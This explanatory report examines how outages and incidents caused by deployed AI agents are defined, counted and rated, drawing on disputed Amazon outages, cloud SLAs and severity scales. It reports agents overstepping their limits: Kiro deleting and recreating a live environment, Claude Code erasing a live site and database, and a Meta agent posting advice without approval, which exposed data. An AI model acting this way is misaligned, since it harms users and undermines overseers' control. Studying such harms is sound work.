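# Disputed severity definitions and the measurement of harm rates from deployed AI agents

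## Two disputed Amazon outages and how a mistake becomes a counted harm

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, changing records or sending messages. Many companies now let agents work on the software behind their own services, sometimes with permission to alter live systems. An agent with that much access can delete data, break a service or expose private information. Anyone deciding how much access to give an agent needs to know how often such harms occur.

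The usual measure of how often agents cause harm is a harm rate, the number of harmful events divided by exposure, which is the amount of agent activity in which those events could have occurred. The unit of exposure can be a tool call, a session or a software change, much as road-safety researchers measure driving in miles. If a company's agents make 200,000 changes to its software in a year and four of those changes take a service down, the harm rate is 4 divided by 200,000, or one harmful event per 50,000 changes.

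The hard part of this division is arriving at the four. Somebody has to decide whether a partly working service is "down", how much harm makes an event worth recording, whether customers suffered, and whether the agent caused the trouble or merely happened to be in use. Much of the language for these decisions comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping software services running. In SRE, an outage is a service's failure to meet a stated standard, and an incident is an event that an organisation decides to record as something that went wrong. Engineers often then write a post-incident review, an account of what happened and why.

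In early 2026 Amazon was involved in two public disputes over these decisions. The company and the journalists covering it agreed on many of the facts but disagreed about how many outages AI had caused.

### The December 2025 interruption

On February 20, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, had had at least two outages in which the company's own AI tools played a part. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the article in detail. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours.

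An environment here is the set of servers, settings and permissions in which a piece of software runs. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the action as a CloudFormation teardown and replacement in production. CloudFormation is the AWS service that builds infrastructure from a written template. To replace an environment this way, an engineer removes the running parts and has the service rebuild them. This is routine on a test system but risky on a live one.

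Amazon quickly published a rebuttal. It blamed the interruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and called it "an extremely limited event". It said that only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, had failed, and only in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Storage, databases and computing had run normally, and no customer had contacted Amazon about the interruption, the company said. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that the second outage had affected AWS "entirely false".

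The two accounts overlap more than the tone of the exchange suggests, and the remaining dispute is over a few words. Both describe a December interruption to a tool for viewing costs. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence", which concedes that they were involved. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. The newspaper's sources did not describe the event as large, and one of them, a senior AWS employee, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

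One disputed term was "error". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* gives the company's position as "user error, not AI error". Amazon argued that its AI tool Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, that the engineer's access was broader than it should have been, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manually typed command. The Financial Times reported that AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and given them the operator's permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. In both accounts, the overly broad permissions and the agent's destructive use of them contributed to the outage, and which one counts as the cause depends on the test of causation used.

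The Decoder argued that Amazon undercut its defence by introducing mandatory peer review for production access only after the event. This is weak evidence either way, because a second reviewer would be a sensible precaution against carelessness by either an engineer or an agent.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is a comparison of two harm rates. Checking it requires the number of harmful events and the number of changes, both for work done with AI tools and for work done without them. Amazon's rebuttal included none of these four numbers. The argument that any tool could have caused the December event does not support Amazon's claim, because an event that is possible with every tool may still be more frequent with one of them.

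The size of the event was also in dispute. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, while the newspaper's sources said it lasted 13 hours. Amazon also described its reach in two ways. In the rebuttal, the failure affected one of 39 regions, or about 2.6 percent. In a statement that AWS sent to The Decoder, it affected one of "our two Regions in Mainland China", or half. Quinn objected that Cost Explorer had gone down for an entire partition (a group of AWS regions that operates separately from the rest), which would make the share 100 percent. All three descriptions can be true if the one region served Cost Explorer to customers in both Chinese regions. Quinn's description would have been the most useful to a customer in Shanghai, and the share of all 39 regions to a customer in Ohio.

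The newspaper's sources described a system that customers use, and Amazon replied that no customer had inquired. Both can be true, because people who cannot open a spending chart may try again the next day without writing to anyone. The absence of inquiries is therefore poor evidence that nobody lost the service, though it is better evidence that nobody lost much. Whether the event had a customer impact, meaning an effect on the people or organisations that rely on the service, depends on whether one counts any loss of service or only a substantial one.

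Amazon's account of the second outage shifted over time. The Financial Times, citing several employees, had reported an earlier disruption involving another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's article already included Amazon's acknowledgement that a second incident had occurred and its statement that no "customer-facing AWS service" was affected. In its rebuttal, Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS at all. After GeekWire published its story, an AWS spokesperson explained that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. The company therefore never denied that something had happened. On Amazon's account, the event would not count as an AWS outage, but it would still be a candidate for a count of disruptions that AI agents helped cause at Amazon. Its date is also uncertain. A Reuters story that The Standard ran as *Amazons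 cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* placed both outages in December, while The Decoder's summary places the second only "in recent months".

### The retail outages of March 2026

The next dispute was about Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), citing the Financial Times, wrote in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the site had four high-severity incidents in a single week. During one of them, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account pages for six hours. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

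Two measures of the damage from what appears to be the same outage differ by a factor of almost 300. Rogelberg gives more than 22,000 user reports on Downdetector, a site where people log problems with online services. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives 6.3 million lost orders, in addition to losses from a separate outage. Neither figure is a count of people harmed. Most shoppers who meet a broken checkout page never visit Downdetector. Lost orders are normally an estimate of what people would have bought if the site had worked, and some of those people presumably bought it later.

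Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's technology, told staff by email that the site's availability "has not been good recently". He planned to use part of the weekly operations meeting on March 10 for a "deep dive" into the causes. In a briefing note for the meeting, Amazon staff described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (how far a failure spreads) and linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes". They listed generative AI as a contributing factor and wrote that "best practices and safeguards" for it were still incomplete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*, which cites the Financial Times.

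Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg credits the discovery of the deletion to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document; Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits it to CNBC. Whoever made the deletion may have looked into the incidents and found that AI had little to do with most of them, or may have wanted to spare the company embarrassment. The news reports do not establish which. The draft is evidence that people preparing Amazon's own review had thought the connection to AI worth writing down. It is not a finding, however, and nobody has published the incident records that would support or refute that connection.

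On March 11 Amazon issued its second correction of the Financial Times in three weeks. It wrote that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools "in any way" and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed an engineer's mistake to spread further than it should have. It also wrote that AWS had no part in any of the incidents and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but did not specify which.

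Much of the argument comes from treating "AI-assisted change" and "AI-written code" as the same thing. An engineer who asks an AI tool how to fix a setting, gets a wrong answer and types the command by hand has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. The wiki incident seems to be of this kind, so Amazon's denial refutes at most part of the sentence in the draft. Amazon's "only one" also refers to a few outages over the course of a week, while the pattern in the draft, as Roytburg describes it, went back to the third quarter of the previous year, so both claims could be true.

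A smaller difference in wording affects whether the event belongs in a count of agent harms. Amazon's post attributes the bad advice to "an AI tool", but Roytburg quoted the same sentence with the words "an agent". If an agent is a system that takes actions through tools, then a system that searches a wiki and offers advice is at most a borderline case, because the engineer carried out the step that broke something. The event would belong in a count of outages to which AI contributed, but probably not in a count of things agents broke by their own actions.

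The newspaper had also reported a new rule. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and other early coverage, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a requirement, but it did tighten its procedures in some form. NDTV, citing Business Insider's reading of internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. If that applies to every change, whether or not AI was used, it is consistent with Amazon's denial. *Governing AI Agents*, an undated commentary from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, still presents the extra senior review of AI-assisted changes as a fact, though elsewhere it quotes Amazon's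 account of the wiki incident.

### The steps from event to count

An agent's mistake enters a public statistic only after a series of steps, and at most of them a person or an organisation makes a choice.

1. The event happens: an agent's action does damage.
2. Someone notices the damage.
3. The organisation declares an incident and opens a record.
4. Someone rates the incident, and the rating lies above the reporting threshold, the level of harm below which a given count leaves events out.
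5. Someone attributes the harm to the agent.
6. The organisation or an insider discloses the event to the public.
7. An editor or a program enters it in a catalogue.

Many mistakes stop before the first step is complete. David Loker, a vice president at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the company's database if anyone had released it. Nobody released it, so it was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The public knows about it only because Loker mentioned it to a reporter.

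Harm is easy to notice when a shop cannot take orders, but harder when the damage is gradual or spread out, as with code that works today and fails under some rare condition months later. Loker, whose employer sells code review and so has an interest in the matter, said that companies can easily measure the increase in output from AI coding but cannot easily measure "the causality of what happens after". A company can therefore know how many changes its agents made, which is the denominator of a harm rate, without knowing how many of them did damage, which is the numerator.

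An organisation may notice a problem and fix it without opening a record. Amazon says that its teams go through its post-incident reviews, called Correction of Error (COE), together "irrespective of customer impact". Under that policy, Amazon would have an internal record of the December interruption even if no customer had noticed it, whereas a company that opened records only after complaints would not.

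Counting only severe incidents reduces the total further. According to Roytburg, CNBC found that Treadwell had written of a string of "Sev 1" incidents, the label for the worst failures of important systems. A count of high-severity events would include the March outages but very likely omit the December one, which even the newspaper's critical source considered small. Agents may cause many more small failures than large ones, in which case a high threshold would exclude most of the failures they cause.

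The two Amazon cases differ from an ordinary outage at the attribution step. The company recorded the December event, reviewed it and acted on it, but then attributed it to access controls, so a researcher who searched Amazon's files for outages caused by AI might not find it. In March, the draft of the briefing note included an AI-related trend but the final version did not mention AI, so any statistics compiled from the note would depend on which version was used.

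Disclosure depends partly on severity and partly on luck. According to Quinn, AWS reports an ordinary outage in a short entry on its service dashboard and publishes a summary afterwards if the failure was serious enough. A newspaper reported the December event about 67 days after it happened, because four people had talked to a reporter. In other cases the user discloses the incident. The engineer Alexey Grigorev wrote publicly about how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had erased a live website along with its database of course material, which Grigorev later recovered with help from AWS support. Outsiders would have had no reason to count the incident if Grigorev had not disclosed it.

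Public interest in AI, however, makes agent mistakes more likely to be reported. Quinn, who thinks Amazon's outages are not unusual in frequency or severity, could not recall AWS ever before demanding a newspaper correction over a routine disruption. A 13-hour failure of a spending dashboard would hardly have made international news if an engineer had deleted the environment by hand. Public records may therefore miss most agent mistakes and still make agents look worse than people, because comparable human mistakes are even less likely to be reported.

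Cataloguing, the final step, can add new errors. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on published reports, lists the December event as *Incident 1442* (2026). Its editor gave the event an approximate date of December 15, 2025 and created the record 111 days later, on April 5, 2026. The entry is based on five documents: articles from The Verge, Engadget and Gizmodo, a blog post, and Amazon's rebuttal. The three news articles all retell the Financial Times report, so the five documents are not five independent sources. The description includes Amazon's denial, but an automatic classifier entered "AI" as the main cause. The entry also lists Cost Explorer, the service that broke, among the implicated AI systems.

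The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories and attaches AI-generated summaries, with a notice that these do not represent the organisation's official views. The summary in OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) says Kiro made "unauthorized changes". This matches neither side's account, since the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed the changes and Amazon said the engineer's permissions were too broad. The March summary, in OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), lists AWS among the services that failed and attributes the failures to poorly reviewed AI-generated code. Amazon denied both points the day after the entry's date. The monitor classes each case as an AI incident with realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence.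 That label is defensible for the December case, which involved a 13-hour loss of service, but the March entry presents one incident in which an AI tool gave bad advice as "multiple severe outages" caused by AI.

The steps do not always come in this order. The December event became public through a leak before the company had said anything about its cause, and the people who maintain incident catalogues make their own attributions. But a count means little unless readers know which steps an event had to pass to be included. The table below applies five counting rules to the two Amazon cases. Its rates are based on an invented exposure of 500,000 agent-made changes, and the wiki incident is assumed to be one of the four high-severity incidents in March.

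| Counting rule | Events that qualify | Count | Rate per million changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon itself names AI as the cause | None | 0 | 0 |
| An agent made the change and AWS customers lost a service | The Kiro interruption | 1 | 2 |
| An agent made the change, whoever used the service | The Kiro interruption and the second event that the Financial Times reported | 2 | 4 |
| An AI tool took part in any way | Those two and the wiki incident | 3 | 6 |
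| AI gets the blame for every high-severity retail incident that week | The two agent-made changes and all four March incidents | 6 | 12 |

The bottom row has the least support, because accepting it means disbelieving Amazon about three incidents on the basis of a deleted phrase. To accept the top row, a reader must believe that an agent can delete a live environment and contribute nothing to the outage that follows. The rows between them give counts of one, two and three, and a careful person could defend any of these. The real rate is unknown under all five rules, because Amazon's two rebuttals do not include the number of changes its agents make.

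## When a failure counts as an outage or an incident

Engineers decide whether a service is down by measuring it and comparing the result with a target. The usual terms come from *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering. A service level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for that quantity, for example that 99.9 percent of requests succeed each month. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that sets a consequence, usually a refund, for missing a target.

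The best-known indicator is availability, the fraction of the time that a service is usable. Engineers often calculate it instead as the fraction of well-formed requests that succeed, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose a company runs an agent for one hour every night, and one night in a 30-day month the AI model behind it fails for 40 minutes during that hour. The model was down for 40 of 43,200 minutes, so its availability by time was 99.91 percent. But the agent ran for only 1,800 minutes that month. If it sent requests at a steady pace, the model's availability by requests was 97.8 percent.

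### Three availability figures for one failure

Amazon's Cost Explorer reportedly failed for 13 hours in one of 39 regions during a 744-hour month. The table gives every region and service equal weight and uses an assumed total of 200 services, because Amazon said only that AWS runs "hundreds".

| What the average covers | Hours of service in the month | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer in the affected region | 744 | 98.25% |
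| Cost Explorer in all 39 regions | 29,016 | 99.955% |
| 200 services in all 39 regions | 5,803,200 | 99.9998% |

All three figures are correct. A customer in the affected region would want the top one, a manager comparing Cost Explorer with other products the middle one, and an investor asking about AWS as a whole the bottom one. A target of 99.9 percent allows 44.6 minutes of failure in a 744-hour month. Cost Explorer was down for 780 minutes in the affected region, so it would have missed that target there, though both worldwide averages would have met it. If an outage is a failure to meet a stated standard, this downtime counts as one for a company that sets its standard region by region, but not for a company that sets it for the worldwide average.

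AI companies also publish averages. OpenAI notes on its status page that it reports availability in aggregate across subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that individual customers' experience may differ. An agent that depends on a single model could therefore stop working while the published figure barely changes.

Some companies also count partial outages at less than their full length. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the status records of eight AI services up to August 2024. They explain that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage, which affects a fairly small share of users, as 0.3 minutes of major outage. ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of outage over about 19 months, which this weighting reduces to 2,744, raising availability from about 99.36 percent to 99.66 percent. The weighting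 is reasonable for measuring total inconvenience, but it understates how long affected users were locked out during partial outages.

### What cloud contracts count as downtime

Cloud companies define downtime most precisely in their contracts, because refunds depend on the definition. The table compares the rules for rented servers in AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement*, last updated in May 2022, Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, and the online services agreement that Microsoft (2025) issued in December. A zone is an isolated location within a region.

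| Rule | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in two or more zones are down when | all of them lose their external connection at once | all of them lose their external connection or disk access | none of them has a network connection |
| A single server is down when | it has no external connection | it has no external connection or no disk access | it has no network connection |
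| Shortest failure that counts | None stated | One full minute | None stated |
| Target for several zones | 99.99% | 99.99% (99.9% on the cheaper network tier) | 99.99% |
| Target for a single server | 99.5% | 99.9% for most types | 95% to 99.9%, depending on the disk |

The three contracts have similar rules that give different results in some cases. A single server that has lost its disk but kept its network connection is down under Google's definition and up under AWS's. A customer who loses nine of ten servers spread across two zones has no multi-zone downtime under any of the three contracts, although AWS and Google allow claims for individual servers instead.

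For services that answer requests, Microsoft and Google set an error rate above which the service counts as down. Microsoft counts a minute as downtime for its Synapse SQL database if more than 1 percent of operations return an error. Google Cloud counts its encryption key management service as down only if the error rate is above 10 percent for at least five consecutive minutes, with at least ten valid requests in that time. A service that failed 5 percent of its requests every minute for a month would have an uptime of zero under Microsoft's rule and 100 percent under Google's.

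Companies used to ignore longer failures than most of these contracts do. Miller (2008) reported in *Do Brief Outages Count?* that Google's 2008 contract for Google Apps did not count outages of less than ten consecutive minutes, so a service that failed for nine minutes of every hour could have had a perfect record. In 2011, after a failure spread across several zones of Amazon's eastern US region, some customers felt that the company had broken its promise to keep zones independent. The Register (2011) pointed out that the contract instead counted five-minute periods in which the whole region met Amazon's definition of "Region Unavailable".

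For AI models, Microsoft averages the error rate over every minute of the month and counts a minute without requests as free of errors. Under this rule, the nightly agent described above would have an uptime of 99.91 percent. Microsoft pays a refund only when uptime falls below 99.9 percent, so the customer would get nothing for a night on which two-thirds of the work failed.

The exclusions matter even more for counting agent harms. All three companies exclude failures caused by the customer's software, and AWS and Microsoft also exclude those caused by the customer's actions. Microsoft's exclusions also cover faulty instructions and operations that the customer starts, such as stopping a server. So if a company's coding agent deletes the servers that run the company's website, the contractual downtime is zero, however long the site stays offline. But if a cloud company's own agent takes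 down customers' servers, the lost minutes can count as downtime.

Another exclusion can cover errors caused by runaway agents. Google Cloud advises engineers to consider leaving out errors caused by a customer's faulty program exceeding its quota. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that passes requests to several AI providers, describes 100 agents running in parallel that all retried at the same fixed interval after a brief error at one provider. If a burst like this exceeded the customer's quota, the provider could leave the resulting errors out of its availability figure.

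Customers must also claim their refunds and supply evidence, which Google and Microsoft's cloud division ask for within 60 days. A list of refunds would therefore miss some downtime that met every condition in the contract. Contractual downtime itself is a poor measure of harm, though it is a sound basis for billing.

### Declaring an incident

A program can calculate downtime from a formula, but an incident exists only once a person, or a rule that people have written, opens a record. Hazards, bugs, near misses and alerts can all occur without anyone declaring an incident. Suppose a company gives its agent permission to delete a live database that the agent never needs to touch. That permission is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. A bug, or flaw in the software, then makes a script point the agent at the live database instead of the test copy, and the agent issues a delete command.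 If a lock on the database blocks the command, the event is a near miss. Monitoring software may send an alert, an automatic message that a measurement has crossed some limit. The engineer on duty may then open an incident, or may fix the script without opening one.

The word "incident" is narrower in contracts, and contracts have defined it differently. 21Vianet's 2019 *Azure Consolidated SLA*, a contract for the Chinese version of Microsoft's cloud, defined an incident as any set of circumstances that led to a missed service level. Microsoft now uses the word for any event that results in downtime. If a service failed for five minutes but still met its monthly target, the failure would be an incident only under the newer definition. The blocked deletion would not be an incident under either.

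Public monitors also have to decide which failures count as incidents. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) classifies the outage as a "limited" incident, while noting that nobody reported an injury or a violation of rights and that a commercial AI service is not critical infrastructure. By that reasoning, almost any loss of an AI service counts as an incident.

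In some companies any engineer can declare an incident, while others leave the decision to the engineer on duty or a manager. The trigger may be an alert, a customer's complaint or a colleague who notices something odd. Once an incident is declared, someone has to coordinate the response, keep a timeline and often write a review, which discourages people from declaring one. If managers judge a team by its number of incidents, its members also have a reason to repair small failures quietly. Fear of legal liability may have a similar effect. Microsoft addresses this by stating in its contract that its outage notices are "not a confirmation of missed Service Levels", so it can announce an outage without conceding that it owes a refund.

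After recording its incidents, a company still has to decide how to count them. *Incident Metrics*, a page in the public handbook of the software development platform GitLab, explains the company's rules in unusual detail. GitLab counts every incident that has a recorded time of resolution, even if someone later cancelled it or merged it with another. The count can therefore include false alarms and include the same failure twice, but it omits failures that nobody declared. GitLab chose this rule so that delays in closing the paperwork would not affect the figures.

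GitLab measures recovery from the start of customer impact to the fix. If nobody has recorded when the impact began, it measures from when someone declares the incident. An agent's mistake that goes unnoticed for three days and takes 20 minutes to repair could then appear as a 20-minute incident. GitLab calls its summary figure MTTR, in which the M usually stands for "mean", but calculates a median. For five incidents lasting 10, 15, 20, 25 and 780 minutes, the median is 20 minutes and the mean is 170. In a month with these incidents, GitLab would meet a target of under 30 minutes despite the 13-hour failure.

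Another GitLab metric is the share of serious incidents detected internally. An incident qualifies only if an automatic alert had fired by the time someone opened the incident record. If an employee reads a log, sees that an agent has corrupted files and declares an incident, GitLab does not count it as internally detected, even though nobody outside the company had noticed. This rule makes sense for testing the company's alarms, but anyone who used the metric to estimate how often customers find problems first would get too high a figure.

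Incidents and outages are also different units. In the 18 Microsoft systems studied in *Assess and Summarize* (2023), an outage had 9.36 related incidents on average. Comparing one company's incidents with another's outages could therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of nine. Among AI providers, Chu and colleagues found some outages with no incident report and some incident reports with no outage.

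### Comparing status pages with other evidence

Most companies announce failures on a status page, which outsiders can compare with user complaints. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Uptime Archive*, compared the two sources for the code-hosting service GitHub and for AWS. User reports coincided with four of the five major failures GitHub announced, but with only two of AWS's four. Many of the minor failures on the official pages had no matching user reports. Across all the services studied, failures reported by users were more frequent and shorter than those on status pages. Operators also rated most failures as mild, while the number of user reports suggested moderate severity.

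Neither source is complete. In July 2020 GitHub's staff began investigating a major failure at 4:06 a.m. UTC, but nobody reported it until Europe woke up, because most users were asleep or had finished work. If the engineers had fixed it before then, a count based on complaints would have missed it. A complaint may also be caused by a problem with the user's own internet connection.

AI services have had the opposite delay. On June 18, 2026, part of Anthropic's Claude service failed. Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) puts the impact between 06:55 and 07:40 UTC, but the earliest notice in the record dates from 07:41 and the last from 08:19. A researcher who measured the outage by these notices would get 38 minutes, none of which overlap with the 45 minutes of actual impact. StatusGator (2026), a monitoring company, wrote that it had warned its customers nearly 40 minutes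 before Anthropic acknowledged the problem. StatusGator sells such warnings, but its claim is consistent with Anthropic's own times.

Sources sometimes disagree about which services failed. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on September 3, 2026, which their operators confirmed. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* cites only user reports for Google's Gemini. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists all four outages as confirmed by the companies, but the explanation below it names only three services. A researcher could count three or four failures that day, or one if they had a common cause, though Notebookcheck found no documented cause.

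The number of failures in larger datasets depends heavily on how they are counted. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) built a registry of AI outages from status pages and other records, collecting 5,291 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 for 17 companies that develop AI models. Merging reports of the same event left 3,085 incidents, and keeping only failures that affected developers and lasted one to 24 hours left 709. The Chinese company Moonshot had opened 35 tickets, one an hour, for a single outage. That is almost as many as the 36 incidents OpenAI logged in all of July 2026, according to Notebookcheck.

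The choice of unit can change which company looks less reliable. In Wu's registry, Anthropic had 303 of the longer disruptions and OpenAI had 175, but OpenAI's totaled 887 hours and Anthropic's 838. The internet-measurement company Ookla instead counted days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of complaints on Ookla's site Downdetector. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*, four AI services had a combined 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two.

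These figures cover different periods and products, but Ookla's method probably explains part of the gap. Ookla based each service's threshold on that service's own median, so a fast-growing service can pass it just because it has more users to report problems. Claude's average daily reports tripled between February and March 2026. The rise in disruption days is good evidence that more people noticed trouble with Claude, but weaker evidence that Claude failed 20 times as often as ChatGPT. Wu's count of hours does not support that ratio.

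None of these sources is designed to measure how often agents cause outages. According to Wu, 95 percent of the companies' status reports do not state a root cause. A researcher who found an outage on a status page usually could not tell whether an agent had made the change that caused it.

### Wrong results and mistakes undone

An agent can also do damage without taking anything down. Suppose an agent that processes refunds enters the wrong amount in 4,000 accounts. Each request succeeds, so availability is 100 percent. Under Microsoft's uptime rule for AI models, a wrong answer counts as a success if it arrives without an error code. Google recommends tracking correctness in all systems, but says reliability engineers usually aren't responsible for meeting a correctness target, because correctness often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure.

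The false refunds are therefore an outage only if the company has promised a target such as "99.99 percent of refunds are correct", though it can declare an incident either way. *FailureAtlas* sorts failures partly by how easy they are to detect, and it includes a real case in which two processes updated the same conversation at once and the second overwrote the first's contribution without any warning. A count of agent harms that starts from outages will miss most errors of this kind. Bad refunds and overwritten records may be a large share of what agents get wrong, since much of their work is changing data.

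The other difficult case is a mistake that the agent fixes before anyone notices. Suppose an agent deletes a table at 2:00 a.m., detects the error, and restores the table from a backup at 2:03. If nobody needed the table in those three minutes and the backup was complete, this is a near miss. If a customer's payment failed at 2:01, it was a brief outage that harmed the customer, even if they then tried again. If the backup was from midnight, two hours of new records are gone and the harm continues after the repair. A status page could show nothing in all three cases. An investigator could distinguish them only by checking the agent's log and the database's records, and would need a reason to look.

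### Where to set the bar

The main argument for declaring incidents freely is that companies can learn from small failures. If a lock blocks an agent's attempt to delete data, for example, the company can remove the agent's unnecessary permission before a similar attempt succeeds and causes harm. Recording small failures also makes trends easier to see. A fall from four harmful events a year to two could easily be chance, but a fall from 100 near misses to 50 almost certainly is not. Near misses are a useful guide to harm only if the two have similar causes and staff report them equally well in both years. A company that improves its monitoring may record more near misses even as its agents become safer.

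With a low bar, people spend more time and attention on incidents. In the Microsoft study, the many incidents around each outage took up the on-duty engineers' time. People who get too many alarms may also start to ignore them, which is called alarm fatigue. Talluri and colleagues similarly argue that a company that published thousands of small events would tire its users and could look unreliable everywhere. They did not measure this effect, and companies have an obvious interest in the conclusion.

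A company can avoid much of this conflict by recording events at a low threshold and reserving meetings, written reviews and public notices for the more serious ones. The low threshold matters because nobody can reconstruct small cases that went unrecorded, and researchers can still extract the serious ones from a full log. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), for example, classifies 156 high-severity incidents in systems that run AI models. It can show which causes are common among severe failures, but those shares may not hold for minor ones. Full recording is easier for agents than for human work, because software can log every command an agent issues. Someone still has to check whether an event such as a deletion did any harm, which takes more effort, but a company could do this for a random sample.

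## How severity levels are assigned

After a company opens an incident record, someone usually assigns the incident a severity level, often written Sev 0, Sev 1 and so on, with lower numbers for worse incidents. The level determines how many people respond and often whether the incident is later included in a count.

### A typical scale

Companies write their own severity scales. Splunk's *Incident Severity Levels 1-5 Explained* says that scales usually have three to five levels and that no universal definition exists. The table condenses a typical grid from *Against Incident Severities and in Favor of Incident Types* by Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software.

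| Level | What has happened | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Systems are down for most or all customers, users have lost data, or customers' data is at risk | Executives and all available staff respond; the company tells the public and investigates formally |
| 2, major | Many customers have severe problems, or the product is unusable | Specialists from several teams respond under a formal command; the company tells the public and investigates formally |
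| 3, minor | Some systems fail and some customers notice | The team that owns the systems responds and investigates internally |
| 4, low | Some services may be slow | Engineers on duty fix it and tell customers directly if they can |

The middle column describes harm and the right-hand column describes work. Definitions elsewhere don't always cover both. Atlassian, which makes incident-response software, defines severity as a measure of business impact. In GitLab's *Incident Management*, severity covers both the impact and the resources the company assigns to the response.

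Many IT departments rate impact and urgency separately and look up the result, usually called a priority, in a matrix such as this one:

| | High urgency | Medium urgency | Low urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Medium impact** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Low impact** | 3 | 4 | 5 |

PagerDuty's *Incident Severity Classification* gives the example of a crashed database server that only developers use. The failure is technically severe, but fixing it may be a low priority. By contrast, an agent that has scheduled the deletion of a live database for Friday has harmed nobody so far, but someone needs to act soon. Both events could be assigned severity level 3, and a researcher who has only that number cannot tell them apart.

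Schemes disagree especially about damage to data while the service keeps running, which agents can easily cause. The next table applies three published sets of criteria to invented events. The second column uses Honeycomb's grid. The third uses GitLab's definition of severity 1 for customer support requests, which requires the service to be unavailable or completely unusable. The last uses an example from Checkly's *Incident Assessment & Severity Guide for Engineering Teams*, in which any outage that causes revenue loss or legal risk is a SEV1. Applying Checkly's rule to the data cases requires a loose reading of "outage".

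| What the agent does | Honeycomb's grid | GitLab support | Checkly's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes one customer's records while the service keeps running | 1 for the lost data, 3 for the number of customers | Below severity 1 | SEV1 if the customer might sue |
| Takes a free service down for three minutes at night | 1 | Severity 1 | Below SEV1 |
| Opens customer data to the wrong employees, none of whom look | 1 | Below severity 1 | SEV1 for legal risk |

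The same severity number can mean different things at different companies. According to Rootly's *What Are SEV Levels?*, the default scale in Rootly's incident software runs from SEV0 to SEV3, but many teams start at SEV1. Sev 1 is the worst level at Amazon, as Roytburg reported, but the second worst at Meta, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The consulting site Tech Jacks Solutions, however, described Meta's Sev 1 as the highest level. If The Verge is right, a combined count of "Sev 1" incidents at both companies would mix Amazon's worst failures with Meta's second-worst.

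Even one company can use more than one severity scale. In GitLab's *Align infradev severity matrix definition to include Dedicated*, an employee pointed out that two versions of the company's product had different names and thresholds for bug severity, and proposed aligning them by the percentage of users affected.

### The Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. Only the engineer should have seen the answer, but the agent posted it on the forum without approval, as The Information first reported from internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this exposed company and user data to other employees who were not authorised to see it.

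Meta rated the event Sev 1. The Verge reported that the exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reported more than two. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach.

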